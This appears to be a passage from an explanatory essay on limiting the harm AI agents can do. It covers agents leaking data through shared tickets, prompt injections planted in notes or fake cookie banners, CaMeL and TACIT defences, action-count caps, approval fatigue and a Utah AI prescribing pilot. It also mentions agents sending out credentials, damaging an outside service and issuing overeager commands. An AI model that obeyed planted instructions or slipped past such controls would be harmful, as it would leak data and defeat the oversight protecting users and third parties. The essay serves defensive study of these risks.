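Even this stricter rule can fail if separate agents share an environment. Suppose the shop has a records agent that can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside, and a mail agent that can email anyone but cannot read the records. Both use the shop's support tickets. The records agent can copy all 2,000 records into a ticket, and the mail agent can then send them out, perhaps because it mistakes the text for a reply that a customer is waiting for.

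If the two agents shared nothing, the designer could calculate a bound for each and add them. Once one agent can write something the other reads, the designer has to describe the whole system and compute every state the agents could bring about together. In the Hugging Face incident, the overlooked link was the service that all of OpenAI's agents could reach.

Memory links an agent's sessions in the same way. If an agent saves a planted instruction in its notes, it will load the instruction again when it next starts, but a rule that tracks only the current session will have reset. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more material between sessions. It also describes an accidental link between agents. After the exercise in which a prompt tricked Claude Code into sending out an employee's credentials, staff shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out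 that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

New links can also form after a designer has checked the system. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) gives the example of a group of agents that manages deliveries. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents maintain communications. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Then the checkers learn to keep old routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken connections. When the supervisor next closes a region, a checker passes an old route through a repaired connection to a dispatcher, and vehicles continue to enter even though every agent has stayed within its role.

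Han and Boyle call a group of agents reversible if an authorised supervisor can take away one of its abilities, keep it from returning as the agents adapt, and later restore useful work safely. This concerns what the group can do in future, and does not undo harm it has already caused. To make the idea precise, they set a maximum risk *ε* of the prohibited effect and a minimum level of useful service *u*. As the group develops, there must always be at least one intervention available that satisfies

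risk ≤ *ε* and service ≥ *u*

Suppose the supervisor will accept a 1% risk that a vehicle enters the closed region, and wants at least 90% of other deliveries to continue. With invented figures, the options might be:

| Intervention | Risk | Other deliveries | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 60% | 95% | No |
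| Require current authorisation for each dispatch, after they learn | 0.5% | 92% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

The authorisation check works because it controls the vehicles themselves, so the agents can keep their old routes but cannot use them in the closed region. Han and Boyle want supervisors to have such a replacement tested and ready before the old restriction stops working. They also want repairs to go through an approval process that the agents cannot modify, since a repair agent may treat a connection that the supervisor cut deliberately as an ordinary fault.

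This is a research proposal that they have not yet tested. Their measure of risk covers only the adaptations the designer has listed, and they accept that agents may find a way around any single check. The safest place for a check is therefore one that every route to the harm must pass through, such as the payment system for refunds, but some harms have no such place.

### A limit on acting alone

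Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. This limit doesn't require anyone to know which harm to look for. Nobody can fully observe the state of the world to check whether a catastrophe is approaching, but developers can list an agent's actions and count them. Regulators often judge an AI model by the amount of computation used to train it, but Osogami argues that this misses agents whose abilities come largely from reasoning while they run.

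Regulators would raise the limit gradually, allowing sequences of *T* actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carried very low risk. This cap helps with risks that build up steadily, such as the 0.1% chance of disaster per step, which becomes 63% over 1,000 steps. It also suits the refund agent, because each extra action adds at most $499.99 to the possible loss.

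The approach works less well when actions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read records and send messages does no harm with either action alone, but it can leak all the records by reading them and sending them in a message. Evidence about shorter sequences would not reveal this danger. No one can test every sequence either, because an agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further research and acknowledges that a longer sequence is not always more dangerous.

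The limit's value also depends on the human review. If the reviewer only restarts the count, two runs of 100 actions can do whatever one run of 200 could, so the reviewer must examine both what the agent has already changed and what it plans to do next. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut themselves down at the limit. If an agent is misaligned, a gateway outside it would have to do the counting.

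When several agents work together, Osogami would treat all their connected actions as one graph and limit its size. A central controller could do this for the shop's 50 agents. But Osogami has no solution for agents that combine their efforts without anyone planning it, and Han and Boyle likewise leave open how to restrict agents that belong to several organisations. The market access rule has a similar gap, because it requires each broker to limit only what a customer trades through that broker. A customer who uses five brokers therefore has five separate limits.

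## How much usefulness is lost

A review after every 100 actions limits the harm an agent can do unnoticed, but it also interrupts the agent's work. Limits like this reduce an agent's usefulness in three ways. They make some tasks impossible. For example, a shield that keeps an agent off ice also stops it from fetching a parcel that lies there. They make other tasks slower. They also take up people's attention, because somebody has to handle the requests that the rules don't settle. Researchers have mostly measured the first effect, although the third may matter more in daily use.

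### A plan that data cannot change

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL to protect agents from instructions planted in the data they read (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL separates planning from reading.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the notes of Tuesday's meeting and email the summary to Priya. An outsider has planted a sentence in the notes telling the agent to send the company's customer list to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

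1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised, looks up Priya's address and sends her the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
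4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. If only people who attended the meeting may read the notes, the same restriction applies to the summary.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the label. If Priya attended the meeting, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks it.

The planted sentence may make the quarantined model write a bad summary. But it can't add a step to the program, and no step in the program opens the customer list. As with Progent, though, a misaligned planning model could write a program with steps that steal the list, and then only the labels could stop the theft.

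In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for such a strong guarantee. But those tasks were fairly predictable, and CaMeL has done much worse in some later tests.

### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

Paying a bill takes two predictable steps, reading the bill and sending the money. Carrying out the to-do list in Alice's email takes steps that can't be predicted from the request, because they are in the email, which CaMeL's planning model never receives.

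*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. It adds 60 tasks that all require this, involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. A checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and the agent has to follow that instruction while ignoring a malicious one in an advertisement. Without any defence, agents based on three of the four main models solved between 52% and 60% of the tasks. With CaMeL, no agent solved any. Progent, which had barely reduced the share of tasks solved on AgentDojo, cut the same three models' scores to between 7% and 25%, because it was worse at assigning the right permissions when there were more tools.

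Li and colleagues chose the kind of task that fixed plans handle worst. They also instructed the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the scores leave out tasks that a quick question might have rescued. If a fraction *r* of an operator's tasks needs a new plan partway through, and a fixed plan fails at all of those, then the most it can complete is

1 − *r*

That ceiling is about 94% on AgentDojo and zero on *AgentDyn*. An operator would have to estimate *r* for its own work before it could predict much from either benchmark.

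More capable models lose less usefulness, probably because they write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

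*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a similar failure in another system. A plan used the quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The model picked one from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that sender's address without checking it.

Planning in advance is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for anything that might appear, such as a cookie banner. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models. Attackers could still use a fake cookie banner to send the agent down a branch written for real ones.

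### Labels that spread

Even a good plan can fail if the labels block one of its steps. *SPA* (2026) measures the effect of labels separately from the effect of planning ahead. On AgentDojo, its agent solved 53% of tasks with an advance plan alone and 29% when the system also enforced labels. The share of successful attacks fell from 0.4% to zero. The labels therefore stopped very few attacks in this test, but a low attack rate on one benchmark is a much weaker guarantee than a rule that holds whatever the attacker tries.

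Labels make agents less useful as they accumulate, a problem security researchers call label creep. Suppose an agent reads one confidential salary while preparing a report. A cautious system then treats everything the agent writes as confidential, even an unrelated note. If another agent reads that note, its later work becomes confidential too.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how sensitive labels spread in more than 9,000 random tasks. It measures the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, and so did dividing the work among more agents. But if every agent can talk to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections to monitor, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Labels spread even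 with an ideal arrangement of connections. The simulation contained no language models, and a call under a sensitive label might not be blocked, so these figures don't measure failed tasks.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need ways to remove labels. For example, the number of people on a payroll may be harmless even though it comes from a confidential file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for programming agents that makes such exceptions explicit. It reports that realistic banking tasks were still possible, but that some required softer defences. Each exception makes the agent more useful, but it is also another decision the operator could get wrong.

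### Systems that cost less

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, TACIT, which lets an agent see the result of each step before choosing the next but hides secrets from it. The agent acts by writing short programs, and a compiler checks each one before it runs. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and a program may perform a calculation on the contents only if that calculation has no access to files, the network or anything else outside it. The result stays wrapped, so if the agent prints it, the user sees the text and the agent sees asterisks. A separate trusted model can summarise a secret document, but its summary is wrapped too.

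TACIT doesn't trust the agent's main model, which makes it more relevant to misalignment than CaMeL. In 131 trials with each of two models, no wrapped secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, secrets leaked in 1.5% of trials with one model and 8.4% with the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99% of its legitimate tasks with the secrets wrapped. TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing or through outside programs the agent is allowed to start.

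On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tools. On a test of repairing real software, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. These two tests mainly show that agents can work in an unfamiliar programming language, since neither involved wrapping secrets. On AgentDojo, TACIT was about as useful as CaMeL and failed to stop one attack.

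*SecureClaw* (2026), which also lets an agent choose its steps as it goes, completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In the same comparison, CaMeL completed 29, far below its 2025 score. CaMeL's results evidently depend heavily on the model and on how testers connect it to the benchmark. One known difficulty is that its planning model needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because it can't look at the output to work out the format.

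Training has reduced usefulness the least. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model to resist planted instructions, and the model solved 43 of the 60 *AgentDyn* tasks, the same number as before. But training doesn't change the reachable set, so it can't lower a worst-case bound.

### Delays

Automatic checks usually add very little time. TACIT's compiler takes less than a second to check a typical program. At most 8% of the programs needed another attempt, and the agent usually fixed them in one or two. A virtual machine takes longer to start than a sandbox, but it only has to start once per session.

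Some delays are deliberate, such as the 48-hour wait on refunds, and the operator can weigh them in advance. Waiting for people is less predictable. Suppose a programming job takes 40 commands, the agent asks permission for each, and the developer takes five minutes on average to notice the request. The agent then waits 200 minutes, even if the commands take only ten minutes to run.

### Approval fatigue

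Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Users paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw, which became apparent within weeks. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Experienced users set the agent to proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted it more often.

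One way Anthropic reduced the burden of permission requests was to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can work largely without asking. This cut the number of requests by 84%, which would leave about 6 requests and 32 minutes of waiting in the programming example.

The other was auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager ones, which go further than the user wanted. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 10 are overeager. Auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 and let about 2 run. It would also block about 4 of the 990 harmless ones, so the user would have about 12 blocked commands to consider instead of 1,000 requests. A user who had stopped reading and approved 93% of requests at random would let about 9 of the 10 overeager commands run.

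Auto mode therefore looks better than a tired person on both counts. But it doesn't lower the worst case, because a command it misses could be the most harmful one available. The sandbox lowers the worst case by limiting what any command can do, so Anthropic treats auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox.

Better rules about when to ask may not save much attention. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often different rules would have interrupted 1,209 harmless recorded runs, and compared this with the 29 attacks they could trace to an action:

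| When the agent must ask | Attacks stopped | Requests in harmless runs | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 0.90 |
| For every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 1.57 |
| When the session guard requires it | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 1.57 |

The session guard requested approval at least as often as the simple rule about writes, though the researchers had hoped it would do so less often. Saving copies of private files before each edit, so that those edits no longer needed approval, removed only one request from the harmless runs. Only 119 of the runs succeeded without requiring any approval.

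At about 1.6 approval requests per run, a support desk with 1,000 conversations a day would receive about 1,600 requests. If each took 30 seconds, staff would spend about 13 hours a day on them. Benchmarks can easily miss this burden on staff. *Bounded Agents* measures usefulness both when all actions that need approval are denied and when a simulated person, who answers immediately and never gets tired, approves some of them.

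### Working unattended

A firm boundary can make an agent more useful overall, because people don't have to watch it so closely. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run without asking for approval at each step. The agent can then work through the night instead of stopping at the first request after its user goes home. Similarly, Anthropic notes that a company can grant agents read-only access to a database far more widely than permission to change live data.

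Suppose an unrestricted agent completes 90% of its tasks but needs so much watching that one employee can supervise only two. A restricted agent completes 70%, but one employee can supervise ten. If each agent attempts 10 tasks a day, the employee gets 18 finished tasks from the unrestricted agents or 70 from the restricted ones. The unrestricted agent would still score higher on a benchmark that tested one agent at a time.

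Mehta and Agarwal hope that the guard Microsoft is building for low-risk changes will bring a gain of this kind. Any such gain depends on the boundary holding, because nobody will be there to notice if it fails.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a state-approved pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can write new prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The pilot is one of three new ones in the state. The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

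A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check only a weekly sample.

The list prevents the AI from prescribing an opioid or a tablet with dangerous side effects, whatever a patient types. It also prevents the AI from treating patients who need something stronger. Some harm is still possible, because the AI could mistake a serious skin condition for acne and prescribe a mild cream, which could delay the right treatment.

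As the review loosens, the AI becomes quicker and cheaper to use, but more mistakes can reach patients. During the first stage, no prescription can do so without a physician's approval. During the next, up to 400 patients could start a treatment before anyone had checked it. Once physicians rely on samples, a fault could continue for weeks. Suppose they check 20 prescriptions a week and 2% of all prescriptions are wrong. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one wrong prescription is

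1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The early stages also provide evidence about how often serious mistakes happen. By the rule of 3/*n*, 100 patients without one would suggest a rate below about 3%, and 500 would suggest a rate below 0.6%. That evidence applies to only one policy, but the list would still hold if the company replaced the model. This is a good reason to loosen the review before lengthening the list.

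The state's agreement with the company also makes it hard to widen the limits casually. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows only the services in the company's proposal, and all the parties must sign any change to the proposal. The permission expires 12 months after the launch unless the parties extend it.

### The pressure to widen limits

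Most operators have no such formal procedure. Anthropic says its developers are more productive now that Claude routinely has access the company would have refused a year earlier. It argues that once agents can do the work of a person or a team, not using them means giving up so much that the balance strongly favours adoption, as long as the products can be made safe.

That can be a good reason to widen access, especially if better training and safeguards have made failures less likely. But operators may also widen access because they see the benefits every day and rarely see the worst case. If an agent's access carries a 10% chance of disaster each year, nine in ten operators will get through the first year without one. Many of them will probably conclude that the access was safe and grant more.

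An operator can make the decision more carefully by comparing the benefit with the added risk. Let *G* be the yearly benefit of wider access, *L*₁ and *L*₂ the worst-case losses before and after, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ their probabilities in a year. Ignoring smaller losses, wider access pays on average if

*G* > *p*₂*L*₂ − *p*₁*L*₁

Suppose the shop wants to raise the limit on each refund from $500 to $1,000. With 2,000 orders, the worst case rises from $999,980 to $1,999,980. If the agent would save $30,000 a year in staff time, and the probability of the worst case stays the same, the change pays as long as that probability is below

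$30,000 / $1,000,000 = 3% a year

The decision depends on more than the average. If the shop has $1.5 million in reserve, it could survive the old worst case but not the new one, so it should probably refuse even if the probability is 1%. No reserve can make up for some losses, such as a death or the release of medical records.

The probability is also hard to estimate. To support a figure below 3% a year, the shop would need about 100 trouble-free years. Running 100 agents for one year would provide much less evidence, because they share a model and might all fail for the same reason. Experience with the old limit is a poor guide too, since the new limit may attract fraudsters who ignored the shop before.

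Sometimes the operator can get most of the benefit without the larger worst case. If the shop raises the limit on each refund but keeps its shared budget of $10,000 a day, the agent can handle larger refunds, and the most it can lose in a day stays the same. An operator can also grant access for a single job, so the larger worst case is possible only during that job.

### Who bears the loss

The comparison is different when the operator receives the benefit and other people bear the loss. Suppose wider access is worth $50,000 a year to a company and carries a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the access isn't worth having. But if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the loss, its expected cost is $20,000 a year, and by going ahead it gains an average of $30,000 a year while other people lose an average of $180,000.

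If Claude took down an internal service at Anthropic, much of the loss would fall on the company that granted the access. OpenAI's agents damaged Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The stranger who lost a gym reservation had not agreed to the risk either. Third parties like these can't weigh the benefit against the risk, so the operator's willingness to accept a larger worst case is no evidence that the risk is reasonable.

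Liability can give a company a reason to count patients' losses as its own, though only up to what it could pay. Under the agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce, Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's output. The company must also have the financial resources to deploy the technology responsibly. A patient would still have to prove the harm, and money might not repair it.
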